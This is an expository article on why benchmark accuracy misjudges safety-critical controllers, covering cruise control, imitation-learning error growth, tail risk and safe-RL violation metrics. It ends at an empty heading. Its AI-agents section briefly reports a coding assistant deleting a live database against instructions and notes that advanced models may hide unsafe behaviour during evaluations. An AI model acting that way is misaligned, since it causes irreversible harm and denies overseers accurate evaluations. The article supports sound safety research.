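# How safety-critical control systems are evaluated, and why benchmark accuracy is not enough

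## Control systems, failures and benchmark scores

A control system steers a physical process by repeatedly measuring and adjusting it. A thermostat does this for the temperature of a room, an autopilot for the path of an aircraft, and an automated insulin pump for a patient's blood sugar. Engineers call a control system safety-critical when its failure can injure or kill. The controller is the algorithm that reads the system's state and chooses the next action. A classical controller is a set of equations that an engineer wrote. A learned controller gets its behaviour wholly or partly from machine learning, for instance by copying recordings of an expert (imitation learning) or by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Reinforcement learning practitioners call the controller a policy.

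Machine-learning researchers mostly judge their systems by a benchmark score, which is the average performance on a fixed set of test cases. This practice developed around tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, where, unlike in control, one answer has no effect on the next question.

### The closed loop

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the car in front, is a simple example of a control system. A speedometer measures the car's speed and a radar measures the gap ahead. The controller uses these measurements to compute an acceleration, which the engine or brakes produce. A moment later, the sensors measure the new speed and gap. This is a closed loop, because each action changes the state that the controller reads next. An open-loop controller, such as the timer on a toaster, acts without checking the result. One run from a starting state to an end point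 is called an episode.

Most cruise controllers aim for a constant time gap, meaning the time the car would need to cover the distance ahead at its present speed. The industry standard ISO 15622 puts it between 0.8 and 2.2 seconds, according to Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*. One simple rule that they analyse is

$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(\frac{g}{T} - v\right)$$

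where $g$ is the gap, $T$ the desired time gap, $v$ the car's own speed and $\tau$ a constant that sets how gently the controller corrects. Take $T = 1.8$ s and $\tau = 2$ s, and a car doing 30 m/s (108 km/h) 45 m behind another that is doing 28 m/s. A gap of 45 m suits a speed of 45/1.8 = 25 m/s, so the controller brakes at (25 − 30)/2 = −2.5 m/s². A tenth of a second later the car is doing 29.75 m/s, the gap has shrunk to about 44.8 m, and the same formula gives about −2.4 m/s². Had the first braking command been wrong, the second would have started from a different speed and a different gap.

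### Failure, risk and safety

Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, a book on accidents in complex systems, defines a failure as the inability of a component or system to perform its intended function. A failure can only be judged against stated requirements and conditions. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. For automated vehicles, the stated conditions are called the operational design domain. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of draft United Nations rules by the law firm Sidley, describes this domain as the specific conditions under which the system is meant to operate. The shorter term "operating domain" applies to any system and means the conditions for which its makers designed it and an authority approved it, such as motorways in daylight.

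A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm, and severity is how bad that harm would be. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) takes these concepts from the international guideline ISO/IEC Guide 51 and traces the steps from hazard to injury. Any car in traffic could in principle hit a pedestrian, but the possibility stays latent until the car behaves dangerously, say by not slowing down, while a pedestrian is near. Even then, someone may prevent the collision. Suppose, with invented figures, that the car fails to slow on one approach to a crossing in 10,000, that a pedestrian is in its path on one approach in 50, and that someone prevents the collision nine times out of ten. If these events are unrelated, a collision happens on one approach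 in five million. A dented bumper at the same rate would be a smaller risk because it is less severe.

Technical standards define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk (regulators tend to write "unreasonable risk"), which implies that some risk always remains. *Engineering a Safer World* defines it more strictly, as the absence of accidents, but both definitions concern harm. Reliability instead concerns the task, and is the probability that a system meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions.

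The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows that reliability and safety can differ widely. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The software treated the signals as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. *Engineering a Safer World* describes this as an accident without component failure, because the legs and the software both met their requirements. A whole system can also be reliable but unsafe, such as a chemical plant that makes its product every day while leaking toxic material. Conversely, a driverless shuttle that stops in a safe place whenever a sensor drops out is unreliable but safe, because it strands its passengers, perhaps often, without hurting anyone.

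Sometimes one property costs the other. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but at a higher pressure, so the rupture does more damage.

Designers often treat safety as a constraint, meaning a limit on the system's state or actions. The plant's mission is to make chemicals, and the constraint is that it must do so without poisoning people nearby. For the cruise controller, a constraint might be that the gap never falls below 5 m. Constraints can also conflict. For example, train doors must stay shut unless the train is standing at a platform, but they must open anywhere in an emergency.

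### How a benchmark score comes about

A predictive benchmark has four parts, as Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe it: a task, a fixed dataset with one portion held back for testing, a scoring rule, and a public ranking. The score is an average,

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the system's output on test case $i$, $y_i$ is the right answer, and $\ell$ is the rule that turns the difference into an error. On MNIST, the classic set of handwritten digits, current methods get about 99.87% of the cases right.

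Driving has no single right answer, so more of the work falls on the scoring rule. NAVSIM, a widely used driving benchmark, takes one moment from a recorded human drive and scores a model's plan for the next four seconds. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give the formula of its first version:

$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}$$

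$NC$ drops to zero or a reduced value if the plan causes a collision, and $DAC$ drops to zero if the plan leaves the drivable area. The fraction is higher for plans with a comfortable time to collision ($TTC$), a smooth ride ($C$) and more progress along the route ($EP$). A plan with full marks on everything except progress, where it gets 0.8, scores 11/12, or about 0.92. A plan that leaves the drivable area scores 0, and each plan counts as one case in the average.

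Researchers call this method open-loop evaluation because no car carries out the plans. It needs few resources and is repeatable, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, points out that it cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or the ability to recover. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark in which a model drives 220 short routes in a simulator. The model's score on each route is the percentage completed, multiplied by penalty factors such as 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light.

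Freiesleben and Zezulka list the standard conditions for reading such an average as a forecast: the developers did not train on the test cases, the cases are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Weaker versions sometimes suffice. To forecast performance in use, that distribution must also resemble the conditions of use. A plain average counts every error equally unless the scoring rule weights them. The benchmark's designers choose the weights, which may not match how serious the errors are in practice. Under one of Bench2Drive's two protocols, for example, each spell of slow driving multiplies a route's score by 0.70, so two spells (0.49) lower the score slightly more than hitting one pedestrian (0.50).

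### Where control strains the assumptions

The assumption that errors are independent is the first to fail. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) quantify this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a controller that copies an expert errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in situations the expert met. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of mistakes can reach the order of $T^2\epsilon$, rather than $T\epsilon$, because an early mistake can carry the system into situations the expert never visited, where every remaining step may go wrong too. With one error per thousand steps and an episode of 100 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes rather than 0.1. The growth is roughly linear if the controller also errs rarely in the situations it reaches by itself, and if an expert could recover from the controller's mistakes within a few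 steps.

This problem can be worse in physical systems. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that for some systems, a controller trained to imitate an expert has a larger error in operation than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even where disturbances die away by themselves, provided the learned controller is smooth and deterministic. The result applies to the hardest cases. Sufficiently varied expert data prevents the exponential growth, and the proof does not cover some newer designs, such as controllers that commit to several actions at a time.

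Feedback can also reduce errors, so the effect of a given error is hard to predict. The cruise controller above is stable on its own, meaning that any error in the gap dies away if the car in front holds a steady speed. In a long line of identical cars, the rule damps disturbances only if $T$ is at least $2\tau$. Here $T$ is 1.8 and $2\tau$ is 4, so a small slowdown at the front grows from car to car. Real products behave this way. Korbmacher and colleagues report an experiment in which a disturbance of 6 mph grew to 19 mph along a line of eight cars, until the last one fell below the minimum speed of its cruise control. Averaging results over runs of a single car behind a steady leader would not have revealed this growth.

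*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence on learned controllers. It tested six leading driving models on ordinary turns. Four of the models had a score on the NAVSIM benchmark, and their plans succeeded on 86–95% of its turns. When all six drove by themselves in simulators built from real recordings, they passed 36% of turns on average, even under a more lenient rule. The recorded human drives passed 88–100%. Neither faulty images nor late turn instructions explained the models' failures. Inside junctions, one model's plans strayed more than a metre off course in 2–3% of moments when it planned from positions on the human driver's path, and in 12% when it planned from positions it had reached by its own driving.

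In these tests, a heading error mattered much more at the entry to a junction than well before it. When cars started with a heading error of 3° about 25 m before a junction, the models had corrected it by the time they were 10 m from the entry. Turning the car by 4° at the entry made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed, while moving it 5 cm sideways had almost no effect. Correcting each plan for the car's heading error, typically less than 2°, fixed 36 of 71 failed turns, compared with 3 when the correction had a random sign. Failures also kept later turns from being tested. On one simulator, the models never reached 16–40% of the turns, mostly because they had left the route at an earlier junction.

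Benchmark conditions can also differ from those of real use, even in closed-loop benchmarks. LIBERO is a standard set of simulated tasks for robot arms. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks the same and changed only the robot's setup, such as the camera's mounting, the calibration or the wear on the gripper. Eight models together succeeded in 93.2% of standard episodes, 91.4% under the smallest changes, 76.7% at the middle of five levels and 50.9% at the highest. A careful operator might notice the large changes at the highest level, such as a camera moved 50 degrees around the workspace. Calibration drift is easier to miss, since it leaves the camera images unchanged.

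Finally, a simulator restores the starting state after every episode, so a crash affects only one entry in an average and the next attempt begins with an intact car. Real systems do not reset after a failure. *Engineering a Safer World* notes that a spacecraft can take ten years and a billion dollars to build and be lost in a few minutes.

### What benchmark scores are good for

Benchmark scores are still useful, and their best-supported use is comparing models. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a test in which researchers built a deliberately messy image collection, matched to ImageNet only in size, and trained well-known image classifiers on it from scratch. The classifiers ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracy figures, however, do not carry over even between similar datasets. *Stop Evaluating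 AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) adds that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data.

The evidence for controllers is thinner but supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM scores and closed-loop scores on Bench2Drive across eight driving methods. An older measure, the distance between a model's plan and the human's path, had no significant correlation with closed-loop scores among seven methods. One reason, according to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), is that open-loop measures often penalise valid alternatives to what the human did. NAVSIM still misranks some methods. SafeDrive, which had the best collision figures of the eight, ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to its caution, since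 Bench2Drive can penalise slowness. That explanation is doubtful, because the two methods that moved ahead of it in the ranking had made less progress on NAVSIM than SafeDrive did.

Scores also record progress. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a version of the robot tasks with altered conditions, found that success fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes to conditions such as the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reported 70.2% and 75.7% on those two kinds of change, from a model with no special training for them. The same model scores 99.0% on the original LIBERO, so that benchmark can show little further improvement.

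A benchmark can also expose a gross defect that nobody was looking for, if it contains the right cases. Developers did not notice the turning problem while they were comparing models on aggregate scores. Isolating the turns let Gao and colleagues work on the fault directly. They retrained 5% of the parameters of an open-source lane-keeping model, partly on situations it had driven itself into, and its pass rate on turns in one simulator rose from 19% to 76%.

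## How the cost of failure changes what must be measured

A benchmark could meet every condition for a good forecast, with independent cases drawn from the real conditions of use, and still rank two controllers in the wrong order. Most scores depend mainly on how often the controller succeeds, but some failures do more harm than others. A controller can often raise its success rate by continuing where a more cautious one would stop. If continuing usually works but occasionally causes a crash, both the score and the harm increase.

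### Two controllers over 10,000 runs

In an invented example, two controllers each make 10,000 delivery runs. A safe stop counts as a loss of 1, for the delay and the call-out, and a crash counts as a loss of 10,000.

| Controller | Completed | Stopped safely | Crashed | Benchmark score | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,900 | 100 | 0 | 99.0% | 100 |
| B | 9,990 | 5 | 5 | 99.9% | 50,005 |

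B fails a tenth as often as A and loses 500 times as much. This result does not hang on the figure of 10,000. If a crash costs as much as $c$ safe stops, the two controllers tie when

$$100 = 5 + 5c, \quad \text{so} \quad c = 19$$

B avoids 95 stops but adds five crashes, which is 19 stops avoided per crash. A crash is far worse than 19 stops when a car hits a person, but it may well be less bad when a warehouse robot bumps into padded shelving, and in that case the benchmark ranked the two systems correctly.

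The success rate still matters. A controller that stopped safely on every run would lose 10,000, a fifth of B's loss, and deliver nothing.

Safe stops can also cause problems. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe driverless taxis in San Francisco that stopped to avoid a possible crash and got in the way of emergency crews. The city's fire department reported 74 incidents of interference of various kinds. Nobody showed definitively that any of them harmed a person, but blocking a fire engine can have more serious consequences than delaying a parcel. If the cost of a stop is ten times higher, the crash cost at which A and B tie also rises tenfold, to 190.

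### Errors per decision and errors per hour

B's 99.9% was a rate per run, but developers also quote accuracy per decision. A controller that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so at 99.9% accuracy per decision it makes 36 errors an hour. To make only one error an hour, it would need an accuracy of about 99.997%.

Most of those 36 errors an hour would do no harm, because the next reading arrives a tenth of a second later and the closed loop corrects the course. Koopman and Widen point out that not every radar pulse produces a return, and designers plan for such gaps. If errors were unrelated, the chance that all ten decisions in a given second were wrong would be one in 10³⁰.

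However, errors are often related. Koopman and Widen report that a driverless taxi following an articulated bus detected both halves of it, but tracked the front half, ignored the back half, and drove into the back. A lasting mistake like this makes every decision wrong until it is corrected. A system that makes ten decisions a second and gets 36 wrong in an hour is 99.9% accurate whether those errors are scattered or consecutive. Scattered errors may do no harm, but 36 in a row last 3.6 seconds, in which a car at 30 m/s travels 108 m.

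Whether an error does harm also depends on who is nearby, as with the pedestrian crossing in the previous section. Some accidents, such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, involve no departure from the specification. To turn an error rate into an accident rate, an evaluator has to know how errors cluster and in which situations they occur.

### Could a weighted average solve the problem?

The comparison of A and B contains an obvious remedy. It put a price on each kind of failure and added up the losses, and the total ranked A first. A benchmark could do the same by reporting the expected cost per run,

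$$\text{expected cost} = \sum_i p_i\, c_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $c_i$ its cost. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give a version of this as a simple measure of risk: the probability of a violation times the average severity of violations. On this view nothing is wrong with averages, and benchmark designers have merely chosen poor weights.

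Risk analysts have long resisted the idea. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, call "probability times consequence" misleading, because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They define risk as the full list of scenarios, each with its probability and its damage. Plotted as a curve, the list gives the probability that the damage will reach any given level. For A, the probability of losing at least 1 on a run is 1%, and the probability of losing 10,000 is zero. For B, the two figures are 0.1% and 0.05%. The curves cross, and an average of each would conceal that. (CVaR, the average cost of the worst stated fraction of outcomes, is one way to summarise the bad end of such a curve.)

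Someone still has to choose between A and B, and decision theory offers a way to compare them using one number for each. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, agrees that expected loss is an insufficient definition of risk, since a risk-averse person gives more weight to the extremes. But the weights can reflect that risk aversion. A regulator might count an accident that kills 100 people as more than 100 times as bad as an accident that kills one. If the regulator's preferences satisfy certain axioms of consistency, the rational choice is the option with the highest expected utility, which is again a weighted average. Averaging can therefore still be defended against Kaplan and Garrick's criticism, at least as a rule for making decisions.

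### Difficulties in computing it

Rare outcomes dominate the sum, and tests estimate them least accurately. Five runs in 10,000 account for 99.99% of B's loss. Suppose that B's true crash rate is 5 in 10,000 and that a tester can do only 1,000 runs. B's true average loss for 1,000 runs is about 5,000, but no test of this size can produce that figure. There is a 61% chance of seeing no crash, in which case B would show a loss of about 1 or less, against about 10 for A. A single crash would put B's loss above 10,000.

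Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the rarity of crashes affects training as well as testing. Most driving data contain almost no information about crashes, so the signal a controller could use to learn to avoid them is lost in noise. They calculate that if one sample in a million is critical, using all the data makes the variance of that signal at least a million times larger than using only the critical samples. This assumes that the size of a sample's contribution is unrelated to whether the sample is critical. Critical samples are hard to pick out, though, because near misses also carry information and much of a run that ends in a crash may be uneventful. More or better-chosen data would in principle solve these problems, so rarity alone is no reason to give up the weighted average as a goal.

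People also disagree about how severe each outcome is. This hardly affects the comparison of A and B, which rank the same way whenever a crash counts as more than 19 safe stops. The disagreement matters more as controllers improve. Suppose controller C stops safely in 10 runs out of 10,000 and crashes once in a million. Over 10,000 runs, it loses 10 plus a hundredth of the weight given to a crash, so it ties with A when that weight is 9,000. Someone who weights a crash at 5,000 will prefer C, while someone who weights it at 10,000 will prefer A. Paté-Cornell notes that risk attitudes vary among people and organisations, and recommends keeping them out of the risk estimate and introducing them only at the decision. A single weighted score mixes risk attitudes into the estimate. Publishing the frequency of each kind of outcome avoids this, because readers can then apply their own weights.

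Average loss is harder to estimate when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total. In the "80/20" pattern, for example, a fifth of the events cause four-fifths of the damage. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) reports that in some distributions of this kind, 92% of observations fall below the true mean, so a typical sample makes the system look better than it is. According to *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), the average of such a sample needs about 10¹⁴ observations to be as reliable as the average of 30 observations from a bell curve. If the tail is heavier still, the mean does not exist, and the sample average never settles, however much data is collected.

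In that extreme case the weighted average fails completely. The case probably does not arise for a single car, because a car can harm only a limited number of people. A chemical plant can do far more damage, and for some systems nobody can say what the limit is. For road vehicles, Koopman and Widen worry about a different tail, made up of a very large number of hazards, each so rare that developers may not have encountered it before the cars go on sale.

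### Where averaging itself goes wrong

The table of A and B relies on an unstated assumption that someone replaces the vehicle after each crash that destroys it. B crashes about once in 2,000 runs, so if a crash destroys the vehicle, a single vehicle will almost never complete 10,000 runs.

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, examine this problem with a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a crowd, where there is a 1% risk on each trip that a bystander permanently wrecks the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route scores higher per trip, with an average of about 89 points against 80 for the safe route. But a robot taking the direct route has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips, and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. This process is non-ergodic,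 meaning that the average over many robots making one trip each differs from the average over one robot making many trips.

This rules out taking the weighted average over separate runs, as a benchmark does when a simulator restores the car after every crash. Averaging over whole working lives works better. If we add up the robot's expected earnings, counting zero for every trip after its destruction, the safe route's total becomes higher at the 23rd trip.

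Baumann and colleagues also give an example in which taking a longer view does not help. A player starts with 100 and bets everything on each toss of a fair coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round, but one head and one tail turn 100 into 90, so almost every player who keeps going ends up with close to nothing. The example applies to quantities that grow or shrink by multiplication, such as money or a population of cells, but it applies less obviously to crashes.

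Averaging over runs also treats each vehicle as a separate case, but the vehicles in a fleet run the same software. If 1,000 cars each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of crashing on a given day, the fleet averages one crash a day, and the chance of more than ten crashes in a day is about one in 100 million. If the cars instead share a software fault that has a one-in-1,000 chance each day of making all of them crash, the average is still one crash a day, but the chance of more than ten is one in 1,000. Hospitals would then receive the casualties of 1,000 crashes at once.

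Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The cause can also lie outside the vehicles. A concert in San Francisco overloaded the city's mobile network and, by one account, left a group of driverless taxis stranded on a street elsewhere in the city. Koopman and Widen ask what an earthquake would do. The same problem undermines backups because, as Paté-Cornell stresses, redundant parts help only to the extent that they fail independently. Scoring the whole fleet's losses together, with extra weight for simultaneous crashes, would distinguish the two fleets in the example, which a score averaged over individual runs cannot do, however large the penalty for a crash.

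Even a perfectly computed average of harm is not enough to judge a system, because it also matters who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen imagine an automated driving system that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. With invented numbers, yearly deaths might fall from 80 to 10 among vehicle occupants and rise from 20 to 40 among pedestrians. If every death counts equally, this is an improvement. Changing the weights would reverse that result only if a pedestrian's death counted as more than 3.5 times as bad as an occupant's, which critics of the system don't believe. They object that people who gained nothing from the system are dying so that its users can be safer.

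Koopman and Widen therefore treat safety as a set of constraints. One limits total risk. Others might limit the risk to a particular group, or forbid a car to roll through stop signs even if a study found that rolling through them prevented collisions. They accept that such constraints can reduce a system's net benefit, and possibly even its net safety. This drawback is real and underlies the charge that strict standards delay life-saving systems. Somebody has to weigh it openly, but with a single score, one person's gain cancels another's loss without anyone having decided that it should.

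### AI agents and alignment research

Two recent works apply this argument outside physical control. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) applies it to alignment, the problem of keeping the objectives and behaviour of highly capable AI systems compatible with human values. Navaie writes that a 99.9% success rate would be excellent in most AI research, but in alignment a 0.1% risk of failure could hide a catastrophe. Unlike mainstream researchers, who show what a system can do and improve its average results, alignment researchers have to show that it will not do certain things and limit the worst outcomes. A pilot review of ten alignment papers found worst-case or adversarial testing in four and independent verification of the central claim in none, though the sample was small and Navaie alone coded it. A 0.1% failure rate is also not the same as a 0.1% chance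 of catastrophe, because failed tasks are rarely catastrophic, just as erroneous decisions rarely cause accidents.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures safety separately from accuracy for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating software. The Princeton team had agents serve simulated airline customers, and a language model judged whether they broke rules such as the requirement to check a customer's identity. Accuracy is the share of tasks done correctly. Safety is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. The team leaves safety out of the overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere cannot hide rare disasters. More accurate agents generally score higher on safety, but not always. In Princeton University's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a leaderboard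 of 13 agents, one with 59.2% accuracy scores 0.95 on safety and one with 73.8% scores 0.93.

However, the safety score is also a weighted average, with the same weaknesses. Rabanser and colleagues credit the formula to Kaplan and Garrick, who rejected it. The most serious violations weigh only four times as much as the mildest. If a crash counted four times as much as a safe stop, controller B would beat controller A by 25 to 100. The agent with the most severe violations on average still ranks third of 13 for safety, at 0.98, because it committed so few. It had violations in 3% of its runs, or about four runs across 26 tasks run five times each, which is too few to show much about how severe its violations usually are.

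The analogy with physical control holds where an agent acts without supervision and its actions are hard to undo. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database against instructions. Agents can also have common-cause failures. Pan and colleagues report that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so it is a mistake to multiply their failure rates as if they were independent. An agent that hands a task it cannot complete to a human has made the equivalent of a safe stop, although the task would count as failed on a benchmark.

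The case against relying on accuracy alone is weaker where a person checks the work before it takes effect. Nobody can do that for a system making ten decisions a second, but programmers normally do it when they use an assistant. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. Many of an agent's mistakes, such as a wrong refund, can also be reversed, unlike a collision.

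The most capable AI systems are difficult to evaluate for different reasons. Aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but Navaie uses that target only as an analogy, because alignment researchers have no accident statistics, no agreed list of ways to fail and no system that stays the same for long. A classical controller also applies the same equations on the test track as on the road, whereas advanced models may hide unsafe behaviour during an evaluation. A passed test can therefore be misleading in a way that more runs would not correct.

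## Measuring how often and how badly safety limits are broken

Crashes are usually too rare to count in a test of ordinary size. But before a car crashes, it has normally broken a lesser limit, such as the minimum gap to the car in front, and cars break these limits far more often than they crash. Counting these violations gives an evaluator more data, although only some lead to harm. Safe reinforcement learning, the field that trains controllers to respect constraints, bases most of its evaluation on such violations.

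### Reward and cost

The field's standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process describes a system whose next state depends only on its present state, the controller's action and chance. The controller collects a reward at each step, for instance for progress towards a goal. The constrained version adds a second number, the cost, which is above zero whenever the controller breaks a limit. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark for such controllers, state the problem as

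$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d$$

where $\pi$ is the controller, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, and $d$ is the budget. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight. At the benchmark's setting of 0.99, a violation 100 steps into an episode counts about 0.37 times as much as one at the start. Published results normally use plain sums instead, as do the formulas below.

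In a hypothetical test, controllers X and Y each run 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, and each step that breaks a safety limit adds 1 to the controller's violation score. X breaks a limit for a single step in each of 20 episodes. Y breaks it in only one episode, for 20 steps in a row.

| Measure | Formula | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean episode cost | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_t c_{i,t}$ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
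| Violation rate per step | $\frac{1}{NT}\sum_i\sum_t v_{i,t}$ | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Violation rate per episode | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_t v_{i,t}$ | 20% | 1% |
| Duration | longest run of steps with $v_{i,t}=1$ | 1 step | 20 steps |

Here $N$ is the number of episodes, $T$ the number of steps in each, and $v_{i,t}$ is 1 if the controller breaks the limit at step $t$ of episode $i$ and 0 otherwise.

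Which controller is worse depends on the limit. If breaking the limit means hitting a pedestrian, X has hit 20 people and Y has hit one. If the limit is the centre line of a road and the controller takes ten steps a second, X crosses the line for a tenth of a second at a time, while Y spends two seconds in the oncoming lane. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) proposes measuring runs of consecutive violating steps because equal totals can hide this difference. Averaging the longest run in each episode over all 100 episodes would hide it again, because X and Y would both score 0.2 steps.

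None of these four measures necessarily captures depth, which is how far the system goes past the limit. For a minimum gap $L$ and a measured gap $g_{i,t}$, the greatest depth is

$$\max_{i,t}\ \max(0,\ L-g_{i,t})$$

If the minimum gap is 5 m, gaps of 4.9 m and 1 m each count as one violating step, but the depths of the violations are 0.1 m and 4 m. Some benchmarks include depth in the cost. In one CRAX task, a humanoid robot must crouch under a low ceiling, and its cost grows with its height above the limit. The same total cost can then come from a brief, deep violation or a long, shallow one, so it is clearer to report the quantities separately. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this, reporting that its training method cut the violation rate by up to 74%, the size of violations by up to 89% and the average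 cost by up to 67%.

### Average budgets, chance constraints and absolute limits

The budget $d$ restricts an average. Designers can also restrict a probability, or forbid violations altogether:

- An average budget caps the expected number of violating steps, $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t v_t\big]\le d$.
- A chance constraint caps the probability that an episode contains any violation, $P(v_t=1 \text{ for some } t)\le\delta$.
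- An absolute limit must hold at every step, $P(v_t=0 \text{ for every } t)=1$.

With $d=1$ and $\delta=5\%$, the records of X and Y both meet the average budget. Only Y's record meets the chance constraint, and neither meets the absolute limit. A cap on the expected cost at each step is much weaker than an absolute limit, though the two sound similar. If the cap is 0.01, a controller can average ten violating steps in an episode of 1,000.

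Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give an inequality that connects the average with the probability:

$$P(v_t=1\text{ for some }t)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t v_t\Big]$$

For X, both sides equal 0.2. For Y, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.2. A designer who wants at most a 5% chance of any violation can therefore impose an average budget of 0.05, but this would reject Y, even though its chance of violation is only 1%. A budget of 25 puts no useful limit on the probability, since no probability exceeds 1.

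Chance constraints are hard to train for directly, and Wachi and colleagues found that most earlier work used approximations or extra assumptions. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) extend one training method to handle chance constraints. With it, they trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone in simulation, and both controllers then worked on real hardware without further training. Some of the assumptions behind the method's guarantees did not hold in those experiments.

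*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example of how a limit on average damage can still allow high damage in single episodes. At each step, a controller can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right and stop. If total damage must never exceed 5, the best controller goes left five times and then stops. If total damage only has to average 5 across episodes, a controller that goes left with probability 5/6 at every step also meets the limit. One in six of its episodes ends with no damage, but about a third exceed 5, and one in 38 reaches 20 or more.

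### Benchmarks from Safety Gym to CRAX

OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019) popularised the use of a cost signal separate from the reward. In its tasks, a simulated robot reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes boxes while avoiding hazards. Its creators reported average reward and cost per episode, and average cost per step over all of training. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) maintained and extended the collection, which now includes tasks with speed limits. The collection became the most widely used benchmark of its kind. Researchers who use it mostly report average reward and average cost, often against a cost budget of 25.

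CRAX, from June 2026, keeps that budget and runs on graphics processors, which makes training up to 200 times faster. Tomilin and colleagues used the speed to test seven safe training methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They trained each method ten times from different random starting points, averaged the results over 128 episodes, and called a controller safe if its average cost was below 25. No method was best in all 24 combinations of task and level. PPOLag, which raises the penalty for violations whenever the cost exceeds the budget, was safe in 96% of them but earned the highest safe reward in only two. P3O earned the highest safe reward in eight but was safe in only 71%.

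CRAX also measures violation during training, with the formula

$$\text{cumulative violation}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\ 0\big)\,dt$$

where $\hat C(t)$ is the average episode cost after $t$ training steps and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. If a method's cost is 50 for the first half of training and 20 for the second, with a budget of 25, the result is 0.5. In the second half the controller is below budget, but this earns no credit against the earlier excess. P3O often learned fastest of the four methods measured this way, but it had the highest cumulative violation on seven of the eight easiest-level tasks. On one of them, a humanoid running under a speed limit, its average excess was larger than the whole budget, although it finished within the limit.

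*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) also measures how long a method takes to return to safety during training and how often violations occur. These figures matter most when a robot learns on real hardware. If all training happens in a simulator, the violations hurt nobody, and an evaluator can reasonably look only at the finished controller.

### What a budget of 25 allows

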